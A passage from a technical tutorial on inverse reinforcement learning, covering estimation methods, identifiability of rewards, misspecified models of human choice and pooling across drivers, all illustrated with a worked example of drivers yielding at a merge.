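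Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that leads either to the goal or to a penalty of −100, with equal probability. If each reward counts once and there is no discounting, the extended 2008 formula predicts that a third of people will take the shortcut and that practically all of them will reach the goal. The soft Bellman equations average over the shortcut's outcomes before the person chooses, which gives it a value of −49.5, so they predict that almost nobody will take it. An analyst who fitted the 2008 model to people who avoid the shortcut because of the risk would have to attribute their choice to some other reason.

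Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions, not in the world. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which still uses this principle, explains that "causal" means each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. The causal version is the right one for a driver who can't know whether the car beside her will brake.

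Both versions assume that the person knows the transition rule. A driver who thinks her brakes are weak will brake early, and a model that uses the brakes' real strength will overestimate how much she dislikes being close. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore fit three sets of parameters together: the reward weights, the real dynamics and the person's beliefs about the dynamics. Demonstrations contain few examples of what happens after bad actions because experts avoid them, but this avoidance is evidence of what the experts expect to happen. In tests on synthetic problems and a transfer task, their method improved the estimates of both the rewards and the dynamics. However, with more parameters to fit, more combinations can explain the same behaviour, so a small dataset may not be enough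 to tell whether a driver dislikes being close or distrusts her brakes.

### Fitting the merging example

With only one decision per driver, there is no need for a backward pass. The log-odds of yielding are θ_close − θ_delay × seconds, so the recorded rates give two equations:

θ_close − θ_delay = log(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

θ_close − 2 × θ_delay = log(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10

Subtracting one from the other gives θ_delay = 1.10 and therefore θ_close = 3.30, so one close pass is as bad as 3 seconds of delay.

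The feature totals confirm that this is the maximum entropy estimate:

| | Observed | Expected at θ = 0 | Expected at the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of delay | 90 × 1 + 75 × 2 = 240 | 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150 | 240 |
| Close passes | 10 + 25 = 35 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 35 |

When an algorithm starts at θ = 0 and follows the gradient, the model initially yields half the time. Real drivers have fewer close passes than this model predicts but more delay, so the first step raises θ_close and makes θ_delay negative, as if drivers enjoyed waiting. θ_delay starts to rise only when θ_close has grown enough for the model to yield too often. Stopping the search early could therefore leave θ_delay with the wrong sign.

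A model can match the totals and still be wrong. The example fits two weights to two yielding rates, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. Suppose there were 100 more merges in which yielding would delay the driver by 3 seconds, and only 20 of those drivers yielded because most lost patience. The best fit would still match the total delay and the total number of close passes exactly, but it would predict yielding rates of 94, 68 and 24 percent when the real rates were 90, 75 and 20 percent. The analyst should compare the predicted and real yielding rates in each kind of situation, as well as the totals.

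### Continuous motion

The backward pass visits every state, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Dividing each variable into a grid makes the number of states finite, but that number grows quickly as variables are added. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that the work in a grid world grows with the number of states times the number of actions times the length of the path. Two cars, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, need eight variables, and only ten values for each variable would give 100 million states.

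Most of the difficulty lies in the normalising constant, the sum over all possible paths in the denominator of the choice formula. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid it with the kind of local approximation mentioned in the previous section. They replace the total reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function, which makes the distribution over nearby paths a Gaussian with a known normalising constant. (This is called a Laplace approximation.) The log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

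½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of control values in the path, g contains the slope of the total reward with respect to each of them, and H contains the second derivatives. The first term is highest when the slope is zero, which means that no small change would improve the path. The second rewards steep curvature, so that small changes would make the path clearly worse. Together they favour a θ that puts the demonstration on top of a sharp peak.

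To see how this sets the size of a weight, suppose a driver controls only her speed, and her reward is −θ times the squared difference between her speed and the speed limit. If the root-mean-square difference is 1 metre per second, the best θ is 0.5. If it is 2 metres per second, the best θ is 0.125. The estimate is larger when she keeps closer to the limit, because she then seems to care more about it.

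The direct calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length. If the analyst also treats the vehicle's dynamics as linear near the path, the time is proportional to the length. Levine and Koltun tested the method on people driving a simulated car in three styles. They fitted a non-linear reward for each style and compared the resulting paths with human driving they had not used for fitting. For the aggressive style, the resulting paths averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour and the human driving averaged 158.2. The match was worse for the tailgating style, with averages of 97.5 and 115.3 kilometres per hour respectively.

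The method compares the demonstration only with paths close to it, so people don't have to have found the best path overall. For example, a driver can take every bend skilfully on a poorly chosen route. In a navigation task with such examples, the new method recovered the right behaviour, but a grid-based maximum entropy method did not, however many examples it had.

However, the method ignores choices between distinct options. In the merging example, yielding and holding speed are two separate peaks. The approximation covers only the peak the driver is on, so it can't use the fact that 75 or 90 percent of drivers chose to yield, though it can still use how gently they braked. The method also needs features with smooth derivatives, which rules out a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at a lane marking, and it assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

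### Sampling, neural networks and adversaries

Another approach is to estimate the normalising constant from a sample of paths. *Diversity in Action* (2020) lists several options, from using only the recorded paths to solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new θ. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) draws controls from the current model and averages over them to approximate the expectation in the gradient. Sampling can cover several distinct manoeuvres, which the quadratic approximation can't, but it makes the gradient noisy, so the step size has to shrink gradually for the search to converge.

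Drawing paths from the current model is hard. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, draws them from a distribution q that is easier to sample and corrects for the difference by giving each path a weight of exp(total reward) / q(path). After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning bring q closer to the current model. A neural network can represent the reward function, so the designer doesn't have to choose features. Gleave and Toyer warn that the method needed several other tricks to work in practice.

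Adversarial methods train one network, the generator, to produce behaviour and another, the discriminator, to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. These methods need no formula for the transition rule, only a simulator or a real environment in which to try out the policy. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, produces a policy but no reward that would still be valid if the dynamics changed.

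Adversarial IRL, the method behind the four-legged "ant" that learned to crawl, tries to recover a reward as well. Without further structure, its discriminator would learn Q − V, which mixes the reward for an action with everything that follows from it. Fu and colleagues therefore split what it learns into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The function h accounts for the value of future states, and g is the reward, up to a constant. The proof that this works assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. Human driving probably violates both assumptions. For example, drivers also care about how hard they brake and steer, so their reward depends on actions as well as states.

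A good result from one of these methods may not be due to the learned reward. Gleave and Toyer report that many implementations wrongly treat the reward after a run ends as zero. In Hopper, a test in which a simulated one-legged robot must stay upright, a constant positive reward for every step until it falls is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. Recordings of merges that end when the cars have passed each other could have the same flaw, because if every step earns a positive reward, the best policy is to prolong the merge. Recordings of equal length avoid the problem.

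These methods seem a poor first choice for a robot that learns from a few hundred demonstrations, as the roundabout comparison in the previous section suggests.

### What economists had already worked out

Economists reached the soft Bellman equations through Rust's models, in which part of the reward is hidden from the observer. If the hidden parts follow independent Gumbel distributions, the person's average value before she learns them is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, as in V above. The average hidden reward of the actions she takes equals the entropy of her policy. In Rust's models, the entropy term is therefore the benefit of being able to respond to things the observer can't see, rather than a bonus for randomness as in Ziebart's model. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. With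 the same features and data, both models give the same θ.

The practical benefit for roboticists is a set of faster estimators. Rust's original algorithm, nested fixed point, resembles maximum entropy IRL: an outer loop changes θ, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations again for every value it tries. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. Since the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values, the choice frequencies in the data already contain information about the future that the inner loop would have to compute. Their method has three steps:

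1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state directly from the recordings.
2. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected future total of each feature, and of the hidden rewards, after every action.
3. Fit θ as in a one-off choice, with those totals as the features.

Step 2 is the slow step, but it runs only once. With 10 features, it requires solving 11 systems of linear equations, whereas an ordinary maximum entropy fit that takes 200 gradient steps requires solving 200 planning problems. The merging example used the same idea in its simplest form, converting yielding rates to log-odds and solving for θ.

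Step 1 is the weak point. If all five drivers recorded in some state happened to yield, the estimated log-odds there are infinite, and smoothing them requires a guess. Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood method (2002) reduces this problem by using the fitted θ to calculate better choice probabilities, refitting θ with those, and repeating. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices directly, usually with less computing.

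Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that also avoids the inner loop, allows neural-network rewards and runs up to a thousand times faster. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) calculate the future totals directly from recorded transitions, so the analyst needs no explicit transition rule. Their method is somewhat less precise than using a good transition rule when one is available, and it assumes that people's expectations match what really happens.

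Robotics papers rarely seem to use these estimators, perhaps because economists designed the original ones for problems with discrete states, such as deciding when to replace a bus engine. They look most useful for a robot's slower decisions, such as those that depend on predicting which route or lane a driver will choose, when many people face the same situation.

### Choosing a method

| Problem | Method to try first | Main risk |
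|---|---|---|
| The robot only has to imitate, in familiar conditions | Feature matching or behaviour cloning | No usable θ for prediction |
| A few thousand discrete states, known transition rule | Maximum causal entropy with exact passes | Computing time if the problem grows |
| Many people choosing in the same discrete states | Hotz–Miller or nested pseudo-likelihood | Unreliable frequencies in rare states |
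| Smooth movement within one manoeuvre | Local quadratic approximation | Ignores the choice of manoeuvre |
| A choice among a few distinct manoeuvres | Maximum likelihood over a list of candidate paths | The estimate depends on the list |
| Few demonstrations, few weights | Bayesian IRL | Sensitive to the prior |
| Huge datasets, a simulator, no good features | Sampling or adversarial methods with neural networks | The reward may not carry over to new dynamics |

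The list of candidate paths is probably the best method to start with for a car that has to predict whether another driver will yield. It uses the evidence in people's choices between manoeuvres and takes little computation, and with a linear reward, any local maximum the search finds is also a global one. The main reason to use a more elaborate method is that the drivers' later decisions depend heavily on their earlier ones.

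### Reporting uncertainty in θ

Many applications report a single θ without indicating how precisely the data determine it. For any likelihood-based method, the standard remedy is to measure how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, because a flat peak means many other values fit almost as well. The inverse of the curvature matrix gives approximate variances and covariances for the estimated weights, provided the sample is large and the model is correct.

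For the 200 merges, the standard errors are 0.41 for θ_delay and 0.71 for θ_close, which give 95 percent intervals of 0.3 to 1.9 and 1.9 to 4.7. These are surprisingly wide for a dataset of that size. A close pass is estimated to be equivalent to 3 seconds of delay, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.5 seconds. This ratio of θ_close to θ_delay is worth reporting because, unlike the separate weights, it doesn't depend on the choice of β.

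Separate intervals for the weights are not enough, because errors in the weights tend to be correlated. Here the correlation is 0.96, so if θ_close is higher than the estimate, θ_delay almost certainly is too. For a delay of 3 seconds, the estimated probability of yielding is 0.50, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.75 when the correlation is included. An engineer who had only the two standard errors and treated the errors as independent would get 0.06 to 0.94. Papers should therefore publish the whole covariance matrix, along with β and the units or divisors of the features. Intervals for the predictions the robot will use also help. At 1.5 seconds, between the two recorded delays, the interval is only 0.78 to 0.89.

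Bayesian IRL gives the same information in the form of sampled θ values, and a planner can average its predictions over them. This is the better choice when data are few or the likelihood has an irregular shape. With a two-step estimator such as Hotz and Miller's, the analyst must also account for errors in the estimated choice probabilities, or the intervals will be too narrow.

These calculations assume that the recorded choices are independent. If the 200 merges came from 20 drivers with ten merges each, the real uncertainty could be much larger than calculated, because one impatient driver would affect ten data points. To account for this, the analyst can draw 20 drivers at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, refit θ to all of their merges, and do this several hundred times. The spread of the results reflects the number of drivers as well as the number of merges, but not the analyst's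 own decisions. Refitting with a different list of candidate paths or without a doubtful feature can test the effect of those decisions. If θ_delay changes by more than its standard error, the report should give both values.

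## What demonstrations leave undetermined

If the analyst recorded more merges, the intervals around θ_delay and θ_close would narrow. But even with unlimited recordings and exact yielding rates, she might not be able to work out the weights, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable if perfect data would rule out every alternative that matters.

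Some of this ambiguity is easy to remove. Merges that all involve the same delay determine only one combination of θ_close and θ_delay, but adding merges with a different delay separates the two. Varying the delay can't separate β from θ, because choices depend only on their product. This doesn't matter for predicting choices, but it does when a robot weighs one person's interests against another's. If one driver's fitted weights are all twice another's, she may care twice as much about everything, or she may just choose more consistently.

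### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the behaviour it produces. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. This is potential-based shaping. The person collects a state's potential on entering it and pays it back on leaving, so over a whole path almost everything cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. (If the path has an end, Φ must be zero there.) She can't choose where she starts, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and her choice probabilities stay the same.

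Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom the behaviour leaves. Suppose people follow the soft Bellman equations with β = 1, and the analyst knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the exact probability π(a | s) of every action. She can pick any function v(s) she likes, and the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

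will reproduce the behaviour exactly. With 1,000 states and 3 actions there are 3,000 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, and the other 1,000 are the values of v. If she sets v to zero everywhere, the reward for each action is just the logarithm of its probability. As Rawat and Rust point out, this reward always fits perfectly, and it is generally not the true one.

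### When the other car starts to give way

A robot that will only face the recorded situations can use any of these rewards, but some of them can fail in other situations. Suppose, for example, that the merge takes two steps. The driver first brakes or holds her speed. Braking has a reward of −1 and leaves a clear gap. Holding her speed leads to a close pass, which has a reward of −3. The log-odds of braking are −1 + 3 = 2, so she brakes with probability 0.88.

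We can now apply a potential of −3 to the state just before the close pass and 0 to every other state, ignoring discounting because the time is so short. This moves the penalty one step earlier, so holding speed has a penalty of 3 and the close pass has none. The new reward describes a driver who doesn't mind closeness but hates holding her speed, and she also brakes with probability 0.88.

In the recordings, the merging car never backed off. The two rewards disagree about a robot that does, assuming that drivers know how often it will:

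| If she holds her speed, the robot backs off | Probability of braking if she dislikes close passes | Probability of braking if she dislikes holding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Half the time | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Always | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The disagreement arises because the usual weighted sum of features depends only on the present state and action. The shaping term therefore has to use the average of Φ(s′) under the transition rule in the recordings, and that average is wrong once the rule changes. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaped version applies the penalty of 3 only when a close pass follows, and it stays equivalent to the original under any transition rule. Changing the discount factor breaks the equivalence in either form.

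*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that no standard model of choice can guarantee a reward that carries over to arbitrary new transition rules or discount factors, even if the model describes the person perfectly. In driving, the transition rule includes how other cars respond to the driver, so a robot that drives differently from the recorded cars changes the rule.

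### Few features or a reference action

The usual remedy is to allow only a few features. An analyst who records delays of 1 and 2 seconds and considers only delay and close passes gets a single answer, because she has excluded a dislike of holding speed. If she adds holding speed as a third feature, the data no longer determine a single answer, because in the recordings a close pass always follows holding speed. Having fewer weights than independent choice probabilities is a common requirement, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Ten different delays would give ten yielding rates for three weights, and the data still couldn't separate the weight on close passes from the weight on holding speed.

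Suppose a feature measures progress by recording how much closer the car gets to its exit at each step. Its undiscounted total over a path is the starting distance minus the final distance, so its weight does not affect choices between paths that end in the same place.

Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state instead. They can calculate that action's Q value from its reward and the observed choice probabilities. The log-odds then give the Q values of the other actions, and subtracting the expected future value leaves their rewards. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of serialised fiction, in which the reference action is to stop reading and the reward is zero from then on.

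Driving has no such natural exit. Suppose the analyst of the two-step merge assumes that carrying on at the same speed has zero reward in every state. This implies that a close pass carries no penalty, and the fit compensates by giving braking a reward of +2. The fitted model reproduces the recorded 0.88 but wrongly predicts 0.88 for the robot that always backs off. She can't detect the mistake from the data, because any reference values would fit equally well.

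Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits the demonstrations. In the merging example, both rewards give the same prediction for a delay of 3 seconds as long as the robot never backs off. An analyst who is unsure of her reward can calculate the prediction she needs under several equivalent versions and check whether it changes.

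### Watching people under different conditions

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, without assumptions about particular rewards, provided that people have the same reward in both and that the transition rules or discount factors differ sufficiently. The exact condition, which *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping, is that no pair of non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way.

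A car that backs off half the time provides such an environment. The log-odds of braking are 2 with the recorded car and 0.5 with the new one. Halving the chance of a close pass therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.5, which means the penalty is 3 for a close pass and 1 for braking.

Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the theorem but help little in practice. If the second car backed off 2 percent of the time, the braking rate would fall from 88.1 to 87.4 percent, a smaller change than the typical sampling error in 1,000 merges. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the solution magnifies small errors in the estimated probabilities.

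A robot may not need the reward to be fully identified. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering the reward from two or three experts in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, it also proves that a reward can transfer correctly to new conditions without being fully identified, if the transition matrices are linearly independent.

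Driving simulators make this remedy fairly easy to apply. In the simulator that Sadigh and colleagues used, the other cars never made room. Researchers could create the second environment by programming those cars to make room for half the participants and giving those participants time to notice. Recordings from two cities with different habits of giving way might also work, but the drivers' rewards could differ too.

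A deadline can help identify rewards within a single environment. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied people who face a deadline and whose rewards don't change as it approaches. Choices at the last step depend only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices show how future rewards affect decisions. The result covers deterministic transitions and requires that people can reach every state and don't cycle through the states in a fixed order. Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions with a known final reward. A single merge doesn't meet these conditions, because the driver never returns to the state she was in before her decision. Lane changes on the way to a motorway exit might, since she can return to the same lane and speed with different amounts of time left.

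### Values or biases?

All these remedies assume the analyst knows how people turn rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function and a decision process that turns it into behaviour, including mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision process would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

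In the merging example, one driver could have θ_close = 3, θ_delay = 1 and β = 1, and another θ_close = −3, θ_delay = −1 and β = −1. The second driver enjoys delays and close passes but tends to choose whatever she likes less. Both yield equally often at every delay and in response to every robot. Observing them in a second environment, which solved the problem of shaping, would not distinguish them.

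Most people would dismiss the second driver as a contrived explanation and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't justify this. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program. Some absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
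- The person looks only one step ahead and gets a reward for whatever she in fact does.

They argue that any program specifying a decision process and a reward that fit the behaviour can also generate that behaviour, by running the decision process on the reward. A few more lines then convert the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs. A sensible pair is probably longer because it has to contain facts about bias, though this is a conjecture. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price is bias. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since an odd one could make any chosen pair short.

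The consequences depend on how the robot uses θ. Reversing both signs does not make predictions worse, but a robot that adopted the reversed weights as its objective would seek out delays and close passes. The absurd pairs do make predictions worse, because a person who follows a fixed rule would keep braking 88 percent of the time even for a robot that always backs off.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which the paper calls normative assumptions. For driving, even a weak normative assumption helps a lot. An analyst who assumes that people dislike collisions can immediately reject the reversed signs. The collision weight that Huang and colleagues fixed at −10 has the same effect, although they chose it for accuracy.

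Researchers can also study the decision process when the reward is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that servers want to win the game and could therefore estimate what servers believed about their chances with each serve. Learning biases from ordinary demonstrations is harder. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision process and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ran into significant practical difficulties.

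Psychological theory could narrow the possibilities further. Ho and Griffiths present resource rationality, the theory that people choose as well as they can given the effort thinking takes and the limits of their ability to do it. This theory would exclude most absurd decision processes without relying on the dataset. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this approach and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice.

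They seem right about what data and simplicity can establish on their own, but they don't show that the extra assumptions have to be strong. For a choice as simple as yielding, weak assumptions may be enough. The more practical concern is how inaccurate the estimate becomes when the assumed decision process is only roughly right.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

The 2022 results of Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and depend on what the analyst wants from the reward. If the analyst only wants to know which behaviour is best for the person, the noisily rational model from Bayesian IRL works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, however irregular that person's mistakes. But if the analyst wants the correct ranking of all behaviours, the only error that this model and maximum causal entropy tolerate is a wrong β, and a model of perfect choice tolerates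 no error at all. Prediction requires the correct ranking, because the probability of a second-best action depends on how much worse it is than the best one.

An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor or transition rule can misidentify even the best behaviour under all three models. This is a problem because analysts often choose the discount factor by convention.

These theorems count a nearly correct reward as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error. Its measure ignores differences due to shaping or scale and runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviours identically. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

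Suppose, for example, that θ_close = 0.03 and θ_delay = 0.01. With β = 1 and a delay of 1 second, the driver yields 50.5 percent of the time. If both signs are reversed, she yields 49.5 percent of the time. A model that is wrong by one percentage point could therefore lead the analyst to infer the opposite preferences. A worst-case analysis has to include people who are nearly indifferent, but an error this small would not reverse the preferences inferred for drivers who yield 88 percent of the time.

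A mistaken transition rule is a more realistic problem for them. Suppose the recorded drivers believed that merging cars back off half the time, while the analyst assumes they never do. If the true values are θ_close = 3 and θ_delay = 1, the log-odds of yielding are 0.5 for a delay of 1 second and −0.5 for 2 seconds. The analyst gets θ_delay right but estimates θ_close as 1.5, half its real value. If her robot never backs off, she will expect 62 percent of drivers to yield at a delay of 1 second, when 88 percent would do so once they learned how the robot behaves. This error is serious, but its size is proportional to the mistake in the transition rule. If the drivers had expected cars to back off 10 percent of the time, her estimate of θ_close would have been 10 percent too low.

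Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions that guarantee this kind of proportionality. They first confirmed that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model can still produce a huge error in θ. For any finite set of recorded continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are almost the same as the model's but differ at exactly the recorded actions. Real people are unlikely to deviate in this targeted way, so Hong and colleagues then assumed that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly curved, single-peaked function of θ. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in θ is at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's.

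They tested this in simulated grids, where a person who overvalued near rewards or underestimated the chance of slipping headed for a goal. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it into the assumed model in increasing proportions. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused a sudden large error in the reward.

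These tests are encouraging, but each had only one unknown reward parameter. With two weights, the curvature condition fails even in the merging example. The theorem requires curvature in every state, but at a delay of 2 seconds, adding 2 to θ_close and 1 to θ_delay changes nothing, so the probability is flat in that direction. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting θ and measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be large for two rewards that rank all behaviours identically. A bound that averages over situations might still hold for several weights, but Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide one.

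### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational demonstrator is often harder to learn from than some irrational ones. They used simulated people, partly because a real person's true reward is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

One test involved a driver merging between two cars. She had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much she cared about speed, and she planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. When she planned 7 steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever her reward. When she planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead, she also merged that way unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she went off the road to overtake the car in front. Her driving therefore gave more information about her reward when she planned less well.

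Chan and colleagues scored the inference by log loss, which is lower when the inference assigns more probability to the true reward. A uniform guess among four rewards scores 1.386. When the model used the correct planning horizon, Bayesian IRL scored 0.690 for the driver who looked 3 steps ahead and 1.383 for the one who looked 7 steps ahead, so it learned almost nothing about the reward from the better planner.

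Noise in a driver's choices can help identify her weights for the same reason. A perfectly rational driver with θ_close = 3 and θ_delay = 1 yields every time at delays of 1 and 2 seconds, which shows only that θ_close is more than twice θ_delay. If she instead yields 88 percent of the time at 1 second and 73 percent at 2 seconds, those rates determine both weights, provided β is known.

The benefit depends on a correct model of the irrationality. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisy, the robot's inference was sometimes worse than keeping its prior. If a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because she never considered a larger one, a robot that assumes noise infers that she values the small one almost as much. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming noise. Even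 a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount in place of a fixed horizon, did better than assuming noise.

For a robot car, it would make sense to fit θ under a few plausible models, such as ones with short and long planning horizons, and compare their predictions on new recordings. If two models predict equally well but give different weights, the analyst has no good reason to report only one set of weights.

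### What a missing feature does to the other weights

The feature list can be incomplete even when the model of the person is right. Fitting the model then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing feature as far as possible. How those weights change depends on where the missing feature occurs in the data.

Suppose yielding lowers the driver's reward by an extra 0.5 when another car is close behind her, and the model has no feature for this. The true weights are again θ_close = 3 and θ_delay = 1, with β = 1. If there is a car behind in every 2-second merge and in none of the 1-second merges, the log-odds of yielding are 0.5 in the 2-second merges and 2 in the 1-second merges. The fit gives θ_delay = 1.5 and θ_close = 3.5, because it attributes the penalty for the car behind to delay. For a 2-second merge with nobody behind, the model predicts that 62 percent of drivers will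 yield, but 73 percent would.

The opposite pattern can distort the estimates more. If the cars behind appear only in the 1-second merges, and each adds a cost of 1.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and 1. The fit then gives θ_delay = −0.5 and θ_close = 0, which would mean that drivers enjoy waiting and don't mind close passes.

Omitting a feature from the model can change the estimate of θ_delay even when the feature is unrelated to delay. Suppose a car is behind in half the merges at each delay and adds a cost of 2 to yielding. The average yielding rates are 69 and 50 percent, which give θ_delay = 0.8 and θ_close = 1.6. The average cost of the car behind, which is 1, is subtracted from θ_close, and both weights then shrink by a fifth because unexplained variation looks like inconsistency and has the same effect as a lower β.

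All three models reproduce the recorded rate at each delay exactly, so checking those rates would not reveal a problem. A better check is to split the recordings by a factor the models omit, such as whether a car was behind the driver, and compare the predicted and observed rates in each group. This matters especially if the robot will choose when to merge. If it tends to merge when nobody is behind the driver, the pattern in the recordings that distorted the weights will no longer hold on the road.

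The missing feature may also be a trait of the driver, such as impatience. If impatient people are more common in heavy traffic, where delays are longer, the estimated effect of delay in a model with one θ for everyone will include part of the difference between drivers.

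## Assuming that one estimate fits a whole population

When recordings mix patient and impatient drivers, an analyst who fits a single θ treats them all as the same person. The likelihood she maximises usually has the form

P(recorded choices) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ P(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ, θ, β)

where aᵢₜ is what person i did on occasion t, and sᵢₜ is the situation she was in. This formula contains the whole population assumption. θ has no subscript i, so everyone has the same weights. It has no subscript t, so nobody's weights change over time. And because the formula simply multiplies the probabilities, anything θ doesn't explain is noise that starts afresh with each choice.

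The assumption about noise is the easiest to overlook. The economists' model that Rawat and Rust describe draws a new value for the hidden part of each person's reward at every choice, so a driver who refused to yield this morning is no more likely than anyone else to refuse this afternoon.

Researchers who use pooled estimates don't necessarily believe that one estimate fits everyone. Huang and colleagues say that a reward shared by all drivers contradicts the fact that people drive differently. They assume that each driver's weights stay constant, because they consider motorway driving fairly settled, but they list this as a limitation. Shah and colleagues also call it problematic to assume a single type of expert, and they fit separate reward weights for each group of people alongside constraints that everyone shares.

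### What pooling does to the merging example

In the 200 merges used earlier, 75 percent of drivers yielded when doing so would delay them by 2 seconds. Suppose half of these drivers are cautious and yield 95 percent of the time in this situation, while the other half are bold and yield 55 percent of the time. The pooled fit gives 75 percent for everyone, which matches the population average but is wrong by 20 percentage points for every driver.

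An analyst might try to do better by fitting each half separately and averaging the results. The log-odds of yielding are 2.94 for the cautious half and 0.20 for the bold half. Their average is 1.57, which corresponds to a yielding rate of 83 percent, but the actual rate is 75 percent. The rates differ because probability rises more slowly with log-odds as it approaches 1, so the cautious drivers' high log-odds raise the average log-odds a lot but the yielding rate much less. An engineer who uses the mean of individually fitted weights from a paper to predict a crowd's behaviour will therefore get the wrong rate.

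Pooling also distorts the weights. Suppose the two halves dislike delay equally and differ only in how much they mind a close pass. To match the recorded 90 percent at a delay of 1 second as well, θ_delay must be 1.28 for everyone, while θ_close is 5.50 for the cautious half and 2.76 for the bold half. The pooled fit gives θ_delay = 1.10 and θ_close = 3.30. It underestimates θ_delay by 14 percent, even though θ_delay is the same for every driver, because unexplained differences between people shrink the weights just as a missing feature does.

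The table gives the percentage of drivers who yield, followed by the two predictions:

| Delay | Cautious half | Bold half | All drivers | Pooled fit | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99 | 81 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 seconds | 95 | 55 | 75 | 75 | 83 |
| 3 seconds | 84 | 25 | 55 | 50 | 57 |
| 4 seconds | 59 | 9 | 34 | 25 | 27 |

The pooled fit is exact at the two recorded delays and gets worse beyond them. At 4 seconds, its prediction is wrong even for the population as a whole.

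### Differences that aren't differences in reward

The two halves may want different things, but the gap between 95 and 55 percent could also come from differences in their skill, their beliefs, or the situations they faced. Each explanation has different implications for a robot.

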